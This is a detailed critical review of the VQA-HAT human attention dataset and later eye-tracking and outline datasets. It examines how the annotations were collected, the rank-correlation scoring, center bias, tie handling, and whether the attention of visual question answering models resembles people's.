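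A more serious gap is that Das and colleagues report no score for the unsharpened blurred image. A blurred photograph still shows whether the scene is a beach or a kitchen, which is enough to answer some questions. Without that score, readers can't tell how much of the 78.7% came from the workers' sharpening and how much from the blurred image itself. The problem is worst for yes-or-no questions. Agrawal and colleagues' participants scored 67.6% on these without any picture, so the second person would have a good chance of being right even if the worker had sharpened almost nothing.

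The paper also doesn't report how many images and people were in this pilot study. If the answers were independent, the second interface's 3.5-point lead over the first would need about 1,150 answers per interface to reach two standard errors. The 1.3-point difference from the original photographs would need nearly 8,000. The choice of interface was sensible, but without the sample size, readers can't judge the claim that images sharpened with the second interface were slightly worse than the originals, or slightly better than those from the first.

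At most, the study supports the conclusion that the regions workers revealed, together with the blurred surroundings, were usually enough for another person to answer the question. It doesn't show that the person needed all of those regions, or that other regions would not have worked as well.

### Sixty thousand pairs, paid by the task

With the second interface, Das and colleagues collected maps for 58,475 of the 248,349 question-image pairs in the VQA training set (about 24%) and 1,374 of the 121,512 pairs in the validation set (about 1%). The work took roughly 20,000 tasks and 800 workers, or about 75 pairs per worker. They collected three maps for each validation pair to measure how well people agreed. They don't mention doing this for the training pairs, so a training map may well depend on one person's habits with the mouse, whereas SALICON could average across 60 people.

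Mechanical Turk pays by the task, so workers who finish sooner earn more per hour. Das and colleagues saw this as useful because every extra stroke takes time, which discourages workers from sharpening parts they don't need and reinforces the instruction to reveal as little as possible. They thought the second group's success at answering showed that the maps revealed neither too much nor too little.

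That may be true on average, but the pay also rewards workers who stop too early. In the first interface, a wrong typed answer would have revealed some of these cases. The second interface supplied the answer, which removed this check, and Das and colleagues describe no replacement for individual maps. By comparison, Jiang and colleagues included four photographs with existing eye-tracking data in every set of 40 shown to SALICON's online workers, to assess each worker against a known result.

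### Evidence for an answer the worker already had

Das and colleagues acknowledge the main compromise in the interface they chose, which is that it is "a verification task as opposed to actual question answering". Its maps show what people thought would support an answer they already had, which can differ from what they would have used to find the answer themselves.

For the question about the game, a worker who has been shown the answer, "tennis", can go straight to whatever looks most like a racket. A worker who doesn't know the answer might start with the lines on the court or the players' clothes, and might be able to answer from those alone. Both would have good evidence for "tennis", but their maps would highlight different parts of the image.

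This makes the maps closer to justifications than to introspective accounts of how people find an answer, because a worker picks out what would let another person confirm the answer. The maps are arguably a better reference for scoring explanations meant to justify an answer, and the validation study tests this directly. They are weaker evidence of where people look while working out an answer, although the paper's title is about whether humans and networks "look at the same regions".

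The maps also mix justification with exploration. Workers knew the answer but had to search a blurred picture for the evidence, so a stroke that uncovered an irrelevant bench stays in the map with the strokes that uncovered the racket. Das and colleagues wanted gradual sharpening to capture both the early exploration and the later focus on what mattered. Light strokes should mostly be exploration and heavy ones mostly evidence, but the map doesn't label them, and easily recognised evidence may need only a light stroke.

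The strokes record deliberate choices. Kim and colleagues, whose participants clicked on blurred images to reveal small circles, point out that deciding where to click is slower than moving one's eyes. They therefore call the result an importance map, and say that the method works best when people have a definite task. They also preferred separate clicks to continuous mouse movement, because the path of a moving mouse is noisy and needs cleaning. VQA-HAT falls between the two, since workers had to press the mouse button to sharpen anything but then dragged the cursor, sharpening whatever lay in its path.

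### Necessary and sufficient regions

Das and colleagues end their paper with a problem about what a correct map would even be. Suppose the question is "What animal is present in the picture?" and a worker has sharpened the cat. The cat is sufficient, because a person can answer from it. But any larger region that includes the cat is sufficient too, up to the whole photograph. Write $a(S) = 1$ if a person can answer when region $S$ is visible, and $a(S) = 0$ otherwise. Then for any larger region $T$ that contains $S$,

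$$a(S) = 1 \implies a(T) = 1$$

Sufficiency alone therefore can't distinguish a precise map from one that covers everything. The natural remedy is to ask for the smallest sufficient region, which Das and colleagues call the necessary and sufficient map, but they argue that this problem is ill-posed in terms of pixels. Hardly any single pixel of the cat is necessary, even though the cat as a whole matters. Someone could black out some of its pixels at random, and people would probably still recognise it. The same goes for the next few pixels, so the smallest sufficient region might be a scatter of dots that no worker would mark.

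The researchers could have tested whether the region a worker sharpened was necessary by blurring only that region, keeping the rest of the photograph sharp, and asking new people the question. If those people could still answer, the region was sufficient but not necessary. The validation study did not include this condition.

In a hypothetical photograph of two cats, either cat is enough to answer the question, so neither is necessary. A hurried worker told to reveal as little as possible will probably sharpen only one. If a model relies on the other cat, its evidence is equally good, but its map will hardly overlap with the worker's. Collecting three maps for the same image and question would help only if the workers happened to choose different cats.

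Das and colleagues leave open the right "semantic space" for such maps, that is, a set of units that mean something to people, such as objects or their parts. Even whole objects are not quite enough in the photograph with two cats, because the answer requires at least one recognisable cat, and no single outline can express that.

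## Scoring a model's attention against the human maps

Das and colleagues compared the human attention maps with those of two VQA systems. The Stacked Attention Network, used in a version with two attention layers (SAN-2), narrows its focus in two steps. The Hierarchical Co-Attention Network (HieCoAtt), which led the public VQA Challenge when Das and colleagues submitted their paper, produces three maps per question, based on single words (W), phrases (P) and the whole question (Q). Both systems had learned only from questions and correct answers, without being trained to weight particular regions, so any resemblance to the human maps was a by-product of learning to answer.

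### From two maps to one number

The comparison has four steps:

1. Scale the human map and the model map to the same 14 by 14 grid, which has 196 cells.
2. Rank the cells of each map from the highest value to the lowest.
3. Compute the rank correlation between the two rankings.
4. Average the result over the 1,374 question-image pairs in the validation set.

The usual formula for the third step is Spearman's. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of cell $i$, and $n$ is the number of cells, then

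$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

The result is 1 for identical rankings, -1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones.

In an invented example with a grid of six cells, the question is "Which game is being played?" and the worker has sharpened every cell at least slightly.

| Cell | Worker's value | Worker's rank | Model's weight | Model's rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
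| Racket | 0.90 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 |
| Arm | 0.70 | 2 | 0.10 | 4 | 4 |
| Bench | 0.20 | 3 | 0.04 | 6 | 9 |
| Legs | 0.15 | 4 | 0.40 | 1 | 9 |
| Court | 0.10 | 5 | 0.15 | 3 | 4 |
| Sky | 0.05 | 6 | 0.06 | 5 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 28, and $n(n^2 - 1)$ is 210, so the correlation is $1 - 168/210 = 0.20$.

Das and colleagues chose ranks because the exact weights in a model attention map are partly arbitrary. An attention layer gives each cell a score $s_i$ and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

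$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ sets how peaked the map is. Lowering it concentrates the weight on a few cells and raising it spreads the weight out, without changing the order of the cells. In the example, halving the temperature would raise the weight on the legs from 0.40 to 0.61 and lower the weight on the bench from 0.04 to 0.006, but the correlation would still be 0.20.

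The drawback is that every cell counts equally, however little weight it has. The bench lowers the model's score as much as the legs do, although the model puts ten times as much weight on the legs. If the evidence in a real photograph fills 20 of the 196 cells, most of the score depends on how the model orders the other 176.

### Why a model that never receives the question came first

The table gives the average correlations with the human maps. The last column covers a smaller set of maps that Das and colleagues selected to reduce the effect of center bias. Center bias is the tendency of gaze, photographs and questions to concentrate on the middle of the image.

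| Source of the map | Receives the question | All human maps | Selected maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random values | no | 0.000 | not reported |
| SAN-2 | yes | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| HieCoAtt-W | yes | 0.246 | 0.062 |
| HieCoAtt-P | yes | 0.256 | 0.048 |
| HieCoAtt-Q | yes | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Judd saliency model | no | 0.497 | -0.063 |
| Another person | yes | 0.623 | not reported |

Both VQA models did better than random maps, but the Judd model did almost twice as well as either. Judd and colleagues built it in 2009 to predict where people's eyes rest when they look at a picture for three seconds with no task. It produces the same map for a photograph regardless of the question.

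The Judd model scored well mainly because of center bias. Das and colleagues made an artificial map with a single blob in the middle. Its correlation was 0.877 with the Judd maps and 0.458 with the human maps. Although this map used neither the photograph nor the question, it matched the human maps much better than any VQA model did, and nearly as well as the Judd model. Das and colleagues suggest that question writers often asked about prominent objects in the middle of the picture, so workers had to sharpen the middle to answer.

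The choice of metric probably raised the blob's score too, though nobody tested this. A blob ranks the corners last, which is usually right. Training does little to make an attention layer rank the corners correctly, because changing a cell's weight from 0.0001 to 0.0002 hardly affects the answer, yet it can move the cell many places in the ranking.

A later experiment confirms that a model's attention can partly match human maps even without the right question. Sikarwar and Kreiman (2022), in *On the Efficacy of Co-Attention Transformer Layers in Visual Question Answering*, studied ViLBERT, a newer VQA model that receives the image as a set of boxes drawn by an object detector. They gave it a photograph with a randomly chosen question and compared its attention with the human map for the original question. Its accuracy on the original questions fell from 76.57% to 10.8%, but its attention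 still matched the human maps better than that of the 2016 models given the right questions. The boxes already pick out objects, and VQA questions are mostly about objects.

The correlation for a single image and question can differ considerably from the average. For one photograph, ViLBERT's correlation with the human map was 0.548 when the question was "What color is the floor?" and 0.02 when it was "Is this singles or doubles?"

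### Removing the maps that resemble a central blob

To control for center bias, Das and colleagues discarded every human map that correlated positively with the central blob and scored the models on the rest. The Judd model's score fell from 0.497 to -0.063. HieCoAtt-Q then ranked first, although its score also fell, from 0.264 to 0.114.

Das and colleagues interpret these numbers differently in the two versions of the paper. In the preprint, they call it "promising" that the trends among the VQA models stayed the same. In the published version, they write that the result confirms their main finding that VQA models do not seem to look where people look. The numbers give some support to both interpretations, because a map that depends on the question now beats one that does not, but no map agrees much with the human maps.

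It is unclear how bad 0.114 is, because the paper doesn't report how much people agreed with each other on the selected maps. Workers may also agree less when the evidence is near the edge of the picture.

The paper does not report how many maps were left either, but the standard errors allow a rough estimate. They rose from 0.004 for all the maps to between 0.009 and 0.012 for the selected ones. Standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so if individual scores were about as spread out as before, between 11% and 20% of the maps remained. This fits the blob's average correlation of 0.458 with the human maps, which suggests that most of the maps correlated positively with the blob and were therefore discarded.

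The remaining maps overrepresent questions about backgrounds, edges and corners, so they are not a typical sample with the center bias removed. They probably also overrepresent mistakes, since the selection keeps a map from a worker who rubbed the wrong corner but drops a careful map of a racket in the middle of the picture.

The selection also puts the Judd model at a particular disadvantage. Its maps closely resemble the blob, so it could hardly score well against human maps chosen for not resembling the blob.

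A partial correlation would have kept all the maps. It estimates how closely two things agree once their shared relationship with a third has been subtracted. With $J$ for the Judd maps, $H$ for the human maps and $C$ for the central blob, it is

$$\rho_{JH \cdot C} = \frac{\rho_{JH} - \rho_{JC}\,\rho_{HC}}{\sqrt{(1 - \rho_{JC}^2)(1 - \rho_{HC}^2)}}$$

With the three published averages, 0.497, 0.877 and 0.458, the formula gives about 0.22. This estimate is rough because the formula should be applied to each photograph before averaging, but it suggests the Judd model predicts something about the human maps besides their concentration in the middle. It may be detecting faces and other striking objects that people ask about. The same calculation is impossible for the VQA models because Das and colleagues do not report how closely the models' maps resemble the blob.

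The claim that the trends stayed the same is only partly right. HieCoAtt-Q is first among the VQA maps in both columns, and its lead over SAN-2 grew from 0.015 to 0.076, which is more than four standard errors. The order of the other three maps changed, with HieCoAtt-W moving from fourth to second, but the gaps between them are small enough to be chance.

### Cells that nobody sharpened

Every cell in the six-cell example had a different value, but in a real human map many cells are exactly zero because the worker never touched them, so they have no correct order. Das and colleagues broke these ties by adding random numbers of around $10^{-14}$ to the human maps, and averaged the scores over three trials. Numbers that small are very unlikely to change the order of cells with different values, but they determine the order of the blank ones. No model can predict that random order, so even a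 perfect model would score below 1.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate, although the paper does not do so. Suppose that $m$ of the $n$ cells are blank, and that a model puts all the other cells in exactly the right order above them. Only the blank cells then contribute to the sum of squared differences. For two unrelated orderings of $m$ cells, that sum is $m(m^2 - 1)/6$ on average, so the expected score is

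$$E[\rho] = 1 - \frac{m^3 - m}{n^3 - n}$$

A more common treatment gives tied cells the same average rank. The perfect model then scores the square root of this expression if its own map has no ties.

| Blank cells out of 196 | Perfect model, ties broken at random | Perfect model, ties given the average rank |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 125 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 150 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 175 | 0.29 | 0.54 |

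Das and colleagues do not report how many cells were blank, but their results set an upper limit. Even if two workers produced identical maps, breaking ties at random in each map would reduce their agreement to the value in the middle column. People's actual agreement averaged 0.623, so on average at most about 141 of the 196 cells (72%) can have been blank. A map with 150 blank cells is possible, but it can't be typical. The real average is probably well below 141, since workers surely disagreed about some of the cells they sharpened.

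This limit also shows that ties do not explain the VQA models' low scores. On any one map, random tie-breaking multiplies every model's expected score by the same factor, the square root of the perfect model's score in the middle column. If every map had 141 blank cells, the factor would be about 0.79, and giving tied cells their average rank would raise HieCoAtt-Q from 0.264 to about 0.33. That is still far below the blob, whose score would also rise, and the order of the models would hardly change.

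Blank cells reduce the measured agreement between people more, because both maps in the comparison have them and the reduction applies twice. The figure of 0.623 therefore understates how well people agree, which makes it easier for a network to beat.

### A network that beat agreement between people

The 0.623 figure comes from the validation set, where three workers made a map for every pair. Sikarwar and Kreiman recomputed it as 0.618 and describe it as an upper bound for models, but the Human Attention Network that Qiao, Dong and Xu (2017) built in *Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering* had already scored 0.668.

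The network takes an image and a question and predicts the map a worker would make, not the answer to the question. It first produces three provisional maps, then merges them with a recurrent unit, which takes in the maps one after another and learns what to keep from each. Qiao and colleagues removed eight blank maps from the VQA-HAT training set and trained the network on the rest by minimising the squared difference between the predicted map and the worker's. To score it, they compared each prediction with all three workers' maps and averaged the results.

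The merging made a large difference. When Qiao and colleagues simply averaged the three provisional maps, the score was only 0.411. The number of provisional maps mattered as well:

| Provisional maps | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.536 |
| 2 | 0.656 |
| 3 | 0.668 |
| 4 | 0.553 |

They chose three because it scored best, apparently on the same validation maps that supplied the final result, which would flatter the network slightly. However, the version with two also beat 0.623. (The correlation formula printed in the paper has the wrong denominator. This must be a misprint, since the formula as printed could not produce these scores.)

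A network's map can agree with workers' maps better than those maps agree with each other, because it can give low values to regions that only one worker sharpened. Suppose one worker sharpens the racket and, while searching, a bench, and another sharpens the racket and part of the net. Their maps disagree about both the bench and the net. A predicted map with a high value on the racket and low values on the other two is closer to each worker's map than the workers' maps are to each other. Training on squared error encourages this kind of compromise, because the average of the maps that different workers would make has the smallest expected squared error.

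A simple model puts numbers on this. Treat each worker's map as a shared part plus an individual part, with the individual parts unrelated to each other. If the correlation between two workers is $r$, then the correlation between the shared part alone and one worker's map is

$$\sqrt{r} = \sqrt{0.623} \approx 0.79$$

On these assumptions the ceiling for a model is about 0.79 and not 0.62. The average of $k$ workers' maps would have a correlation with another worker's map of

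$$\frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1 + (k-1)r}}$$

which is 0.69 for two workers and 0.72 for three. So the Human Attention Network predicts a worker's map better than one other worker's map does, but probably not as well as two workers' maps averaged together. It would be wrong to conclude that it finds the evidence better than people do.

Even the network's lead over a single worker may depend on how ties are treated. Breaking ties at random puts the blank cells in each human map in a random order, and a comparison between two people includes that noise twice. Qiao and colleagues took the figure of 0.623 from the earlier paper and say they followed its evaluation method. If they also broke ties at random, and if maps typically had more than about 100 blank cells, giving tied cells the average rank would put agreement between people back above the network's score. At 120 blank cells, for example,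 people would agree at about 0.81 and the network would score about 0.76.

Agreement between people is still useful because it shows how far a single map can be trusted as a reference. Qiao and colleagues take the modest figure to mean that annotators disagree about which area is relevant, so the correctness of a map is hard to define. To find out whether a model does as well as a person, an evaluator should compare both with the same target. For instance, the evaluator could compare the model's map and one worker's map with the average of two other workers' maps.

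### Whether more accurate models look more like people

Das and colleagues also concluded from their scores that VQA models' attention seems to become slightly more like people's as the models become more accurate. HieCoAtt answered 62.1% of questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for SAN-2, and HieCoAtt-Q's correlation with the human maps was 0.264, compared with 0.249 for SAN-2.

Two models are very little evidence for a trend. HieCoAtt also has three maps to choose from, and its word-level map scored slightly lower than SAN-2's. Das and colleagues were suitably cautious and hoped that their dataset would allow a more thorough check with later models. Their 2017 journal version does not appear to include that check. Its highlights list the same two systems, the Judd model, and a VQA model they trained on the human maps.

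Zhang, Niebles and Soto (2018) later scored three more models, MCB, MFB and MFH, in *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Visual Grounding from Attention Supervision Mining*. MCB had won the 2016 VQA Challenge, and MFH was the best single model in 2017. They also trained a version of MCB using boxes from another dataset to push its attention towards objects and regions connected with the question or its answer.

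| Model | Answer accuracy (%) | Rank correlation with human maps | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAN-2 | 58.9 | 0.249 | Das and colleagues |
| HieCoAtt-Q | 62.1 | 0.264 | Das and colleagues |
| MCB | 62.27 | 0.276 | Zhang and colleagues |
| MFB | 65.22 | 0.276 | Zhang and colleagues |
| MFH | 66.17 | 0.354 | Zhang and colleagues |
| MCB with the extra signal | 60.51 | 0.580 | Zhang and colleagues |
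| ViLBERT | 70.92 | 0.434 | Sikarwar and Kreiman |

Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on a revised version of the VQA dataset, so their results are not directly comparable with the accuracy figures from 2016. Among their own models, the larger gain in accuracy did not bring the larger gain in correlation with the human maps. Moving from MCB to MFB added almost three points of accuracy but left the correlation unchanged, while moving from MFB to MFH added less than one point and raised the correlation by 0.078.

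The version of MCB with the extra signal is a clear exception, because its correlation more than doubled while its accuracy fell by almost two points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the signal dominating the end of training. When they gradually reduced its influence, accuracy returned to 62.24% and the correlation was still 0.517. The original claim was arguably about models whose attention nobody had trained directly, but this result means that a high correlation is not a sign of an accurate model.

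Sikarwar and Kreiman find support for the trend, as ViLBERT is more accurate than the 2016 models and its attention is more like people's. But ViLBERT differs from those models in many other ways, including its object boxes, so the comparison can't show that the two improvements are connected. The experiments in which they changed one thing about ViLBERT at a time are more informative.

Increasing the number of boxes from 36 to 108 raised the model's accuracy on the VQA-HAT validation questions from 76.57% to 80.83% and made the attention in its later layers more like the human maps. Shuffling the words of each question lowered accuracy to 60.2% but hardly changed the attention maps. For example, "What color is the floor?" and "Is color floor what the?" gave correlations of 0.548 and 0.556 with the same human map. The attention seems to follow key words such as "floor", while a correct answer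 often requires the whole question. A model can therefore attend to much the same regions as people and still answer incorrectly. The paper's appendix includes examples of this, and of correct answers with low correlations.

The evidence supports the narrower claim that some of the more accurate VQA models from 2016 to about 2020 had more human-like attention. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position Concepts* (2025) nevertheless repeats the trend without the original "slightly", as though it were an established result. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) reported negative correlations with the VQA-HAT maps for two much newer models, although its maps show regions identified by a separate method rather than attention-layer weights.

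## Eye tracking and marked regions as other records of human evidence

The VQA-HAT maps came from people who already knew the answer and used a mouse to uncover the evidence for it. An eye tracker can record where people look before they have an answer, and a drawing tool lets them outline the evidence with the whole photograph in view. If the VQA-HAT maps record what people use to answer a question, these methods should identify mostly the same regions.

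### Gaze behind right and wrong answers

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Attention in Reasoning*, argue that maps made after the fact on blurred images may not show people's attention while they answer. They also object that earlier datasets don't verify whether people answer correctly. Their dataset, AiR-D, records both gaze and answers. It uses 1,422 questions about 987 photographs, and one author picked the questions for having a single clear answer. The objects relevant to each question cover at most 4% of the picture, so people have to look for them.

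Twenty participants wore a headset with a built-in eye tracker. They read the question for as long as they liked, saw the photograph for three seconds and then answered. They were right 77.6% of the time.

To measure how much people agreed, the researchers randomly split the participants into two halves and tested how well one half's map predicted the other half's fixations (the points where the eyes paused). Their measure, AUC-Judd, plots the share of fixated pixels above each possible threshold on the map's values against the share of other pixels above it, then takes the area under the curve. This area equals the chance that the map gives a higher value to a randomly chosen fixated pixel than to a randomly chosen pixel that nobody fixated. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect map scores 1.

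The participants' score was 0.895, which Chen and colleagues call high consistency. This score isn't comparable with the 0.623 correlation between VQA-HAT workers. Some of the consistency has nothing to do with the questions. People start by looking at the centre of an image, so a blob in the middle would also score above 0.5.

Across 299 photographs with at least two questions each, the gaze maps for two different questions about the same photograph had a rank correlation of 0.709. The similarity fell from 0.678 in the first second to 0.439 in the third, as people moved on to what their own question required. A gaze map averaged over all three seconds therefore depends largely on the photograph, and a model could match it fairly well even if it were given the wrong question.

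### Scoring gaze against the objects in the question

Chen and colleagues scored both human gaze and the attention of VQA models against the objects each question requires, rather than assuming that gaze was correct. A computer had generated the questions from annotated lists of the objects in each photograph, so the researchers could break each question into steps and find the objects for each step. For "Is there a bag to the left of the girl that is wearing jeans?", the objects are the jeans, the girl and the bag.

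Their score, AiR-E, measures how much attention falls inside the box $B$ around an object. If $A(x)$ is the map's value at pixel $x$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the whole map, then

$$\text{AiR-E}(B) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} \frac{A(x) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A score of 0 means the object received average attention, and a score of 2 means it received two standard deviations more than average. If any one of several objects will do, the score is that of the highest-scoring box. If a step, such as a comparison, needs several groups of objects, the score is the average across the groups.

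When a question asks about something that isn't in the picture, AiR-E uses the 20 objects in the scene that most often occur alongside the missing object. A question like "Is there a dog?" then has some relevant regions even when the answer is "no", which the sharpening task could not provide. But a map needs to match only one of the 20 to score well.

The table gives average scores for four kinds of step. The last two columns come from one VQA model with two attention layers, one weighting object boxes and the other weighting grid cells.

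| Step | Gaze, correct answers | Gaze, incorrect answers | Model, object boxes | Model, grid cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a kind of object | 2.95 | 1.98 | 1.59 | 0.15 |
| Narrow down by an attribute | 2.93 | 1.76 | 1.52 | 0.25 |
| Compare objects | 2.72 | 1.86 | 1.20 | -0.11 |
| Read off an attribute | 4.17 | 2.03 | 3.24 | 0.73 |

The grid attention was barely higher on the relevant objects than elsewhere, which fits the low scores of the 2016 models on VQA-HAT. The object-based attention did much better, but the comparison favours it because AiR-E also measures attention in boxes.

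The second column has no counterpart in VQA-HAT, where every worker was given the right answer. For 934 of the AiR-D questions, some participants answered correctly and others incorrectly, so the same photograph and question have a map for each outcome. People who answered incorrectly looked less at the relevant objects and more at distractions, such as a conspicuous skirt in the paper's example. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that misdirected attention can cause mistakes. Misdirected attention can also be a symptom of difficulty with the question, since someone who hasn't found the bag will keep looking elsewhere until the three seconds are up.

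Researchers can compare a model's mistakes with maps of human mistakes. On AUC-Judd, people who answered correctly agreed with each other more (0.895) than people who answered incorrectly (0.864). Models showed the opposite pattern. In all six pairs compared, the two models' attention was more alike on questions that both got wrong than on questions that both got right. Chen and colleagues conclude that the same distractions mislead different models. That is plausible, but the two sets of questions also differ, and the photographs for the questions both models got wrong may contain fewer things to attend to.

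### Do mouse maps and gaze maps agree?

AiR-D and VQA-HAT have no questions in common, so they can't be compared directly. Sood, Kögel and colleagues (2021), in *VQA-MHUG*, addressed this by recording 49 people's gaze on 3,990 questions and photographs from the VQA dataset, with three people for each. Participants saw the question first and then the photograph, with no time limit. They also viewed 195 items from AiR-D.

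| Compared with a VQA-MHUG participant | Instrument | Had a question | Rank correlation | Correlation with a central blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another VQA-MHUG participant | eye tracker | yes | 0.769 | 0.473 |
| AiR-D | eye tracker | yes | 0.710 | 0.523 |
| SALICON | mouse | no | 0.634 | 0.479 |
| VQA-HAT | mouse | yes | 0.612 | 0.339 |

Sood and colleagues emphasise that both sets of mouse maps match their gaze data less well than AiR-D does. They add that the mouse maps seem to overestimate the relevant areas. (They also write that both mouse datasets have less center bias than their own, but their table puts SALICON very slightly above it.)

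It is odd that SALICON, whose viewers had no question, should match the gaze of people answering questions slightly better than VQA-HAT does. The number of people behind each map may explain this. SALICON pools 60 viewers and AiR-D pools 20, while VQA-HAT has at most three workers per map, and their individual habits lower its correlation with anything else. The standard correction for this kind of noise is

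$$\rho_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\rho_{12}}{\sqrt{r_1 r_2}}$$

where $\rho_{12}$ is the observed correlation, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the correlations that each kind of map would have with a repeat of itself. For a single gaze participant, that is 0.769. If the large pools contain almost no noise, the corrected figures are 0.81 for AiR-D and 0.72 for SALICON. For VQA-HAT the result is anywhere from 0.73 to 0.88, depending on whether the comparison used one worker's map or an average of three, and on how it ranked the blank cells.

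This rough calculation, which does not come from the paper, suggests that VQA-HAT may agree with gaze about as well as a second eye-tracking study does. Its low raw score may reflect the small number of workers more than the use of a mouse. But adding people does not always close the gap. *ChartGaze* (Salamatian, Abaskohi and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Tavakoli and colleagues that mouse data from 90 people could not match eye-tracking data from 15.

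Like Das and colleagues, Sood and colleagues tested whether people could answer the questions using only the regions highlighted in their maps. They masked 300 photographs except for the regions people had looked at and showed them to two new participants, who scored 62.43%, compared with 63.87% for people who saw the whole photograph. With 600 answers at most, the standard error is about two points, so a difference this small could be due to chance. The paper gives no score for people who saw only the question, so it is again unclear how much the visible regions contributed.

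### Reading the question like a person

VQA-MHUG also records how people read the question, which no earlier VQA dataset had done. Sood and colleagues used it to study five models that had won or come second in the VQA Challenge between 2017 and 2020. For every question, they correlated each model's attention weights on the words with people's gaze on them, and did the same for the image. They then used a regression to test whether a model was more likely to answer a question correctly when its attention to that question was more human-like.

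The table shows each model's accuracy and average correlations, followed by the regression results. A $t$-value is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, so anything above about 2 is unlikely to be chance. (The paper states the effects for a fall in correlation. The table reverses the signs, so that positive values mean more human-like attention goes with better answers.)

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Correlation, image | Correlation, words | $t$, image | $t$, words |
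|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCAN, grid | 70.24 | 0.509 | -0.059 | 8.32 | 4.60 |
| MCAN, regions | 67.24 | 0.602 | -0.042 | -0.21 | 5.50 |
| Pythia | 66.00 | 0.584 | 0.251 | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| BAN | 65.91 | 0.582 | -0.132 | 3.62 | 2.20 |
| MFB | 65.06 | 0.530 | 0.225 | 0.05 | 3.32 |

The word correlation predicted correct answers for all five models, but the image correlation did so for only three by the paper's count. One of those three, Pythia, counts only under the more lenient one-sided test.

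This result compares different questions put to the same model, so it doesn't show that models with more human-like attention to words are more accurate. The most accurate model, MCAN with grid features, has a word correlation near zero and the lowest image correlation of the five. That also weakens the claim that attention becomes more human-like as accuracy improves, which held here only among the four models that receive the image as object regions.

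Sood and colleagues conclude that more human-like attention to text would improve VQA models, but their evidence is correlational because they measured the attention and did not change it. A short question with one obvious keyword, for example, may be easier for a model both to answer and to read the way a person does. The $t$-values also don't measure the size of the effect, and with nearly 4,000 questions even a small effect can be statistically significant.

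### Outlining the evidence for a known answer

Park and colleagues reject gaze as a standard for explanations, for a reason that has nothing to do with precision. Someone asked for the name of a restaurant may look at several other buildings before finding it. Those buildings are part of the search, but nobody would cite them as evidence. (The argument is aimed at VQA-HAT, which the paper describes as gaze.)

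For their 2018 datasets, VQA-X for questions and ACT-X for activities, Park and colleagues therefore asked people for reasons. In VQA-X, annotators saw a photograph, a question and its answer, and wrote a reason to follow the word "because". In ACT-X, they completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because", in at least ten words and without naming the activity. VQA-X has 41,817 reasons and ACT-X has 54,090. Park and colleagues avoided questions like "What is the color of the banana?", because people struggle to explain how they recognise yellow. They favoured questions that earlier annotators had judged too hard for children under nine, and pairs of similar photographs for which the same question has different answers.

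For a smaller set of photographs, Mechanical Turk workers also outlined the objects or regions that "most prominently justify the answer". They saw the full photograph and the correct answer, so they did not need to search. Each dataset has 6,000 of these outlines, three per photograph, all in the validation and test sets, so models never train on them.

To score a heat map against the outlines, Park and colleagues used rank correlation and also earth mover's distance. This treats each map as a pile of earth with a total weight of 1 and finds the least work needed to turn one pile into the other. If $p_i$ and $q_j$ are the weights in the two maps, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between cells $i$ and $j$, and $f_{ij}$ is the amount moved from $i$ to $j$, then

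$$\text{EMD}(p, q) = \min_{f \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\, d_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j f_{ij} = p_i, \quad \sum_i f_{ij} = q_j$$

In an invented example, four cells are in a row, one step apart. People have marked a racket in the first cell and an arm in the second, which gives each of those two cells a weight of 0.5.

| Model's map | Work | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| All weight on cell 2 | move 0.5 by one step | 0.5 |
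| All weight on cell 4 | move 0.5 by three steps and 0.5 by two | 2.5 |
| 0.25 on every cell | move 0.25 by two steps, twice | 1.0 |

Lower scores are better. Unlike rank correlation, the measure distinguishes a near miss from a distant one. But it also gives a better score to a map that spreads its weight evenly than to one that concentrates its weight in the wrong place.

The same thing happened with real maps. The next table compares two simple baselines with the two attention layers in Park and colleagues' model, one used for answering and the other for writing the justification.

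| Map | EMD, VQA-X | EMD, ACT-X | Rank correlation, VQA-X | Rank correlation, ACT-X | Rank correlation, VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random cell | 6.71 | 6.59 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Even weights | 3.60 | 3.25 | 0.000 | 0.000 | -0.001 |
| Answering layer | 2.77 | 4.78 | 0.221 | 0.010 | 0.223 |
| Justifying layer | 2.64 | 2.54 | 0.342 | 0.393 | 0.396 |

On ACT-X, the answering layer did worse than a map with no information. The justifying layer ranked first in every column, although it was trained only on answers and written reasons.

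The last column gives weak evidence about what the VQA-HAT maps record. The layer that helps write a justification matches them much better than the layer that produces the answer, as one would expect if the workers who did the sharpening were collecting evidence for an answer they already had. The evidence is weak because the written reasons refer to objects, and any map that concentrates on objects will tend to match human maps well.

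Park and colleagues could not properly compare the outlines with VQA-HAT because the datasets share too few questions, but they show two examples in which the outlines are more precise or include fewer irrelevant areas.

### Outlines as a test for a more faithful explainer

Wu and Mooney (2018), in *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering*, wanted explanations that reflect how the model reached its answer, but scored them against the VQA-X outlines. Their system divides the photograph into objects, answers the question, then writes a sentence whose words link to particular objects. Different versions of the system had distances from the outlines of between 2.41 and 2.59, compared with 2.64 for the model by Park and colleagues.

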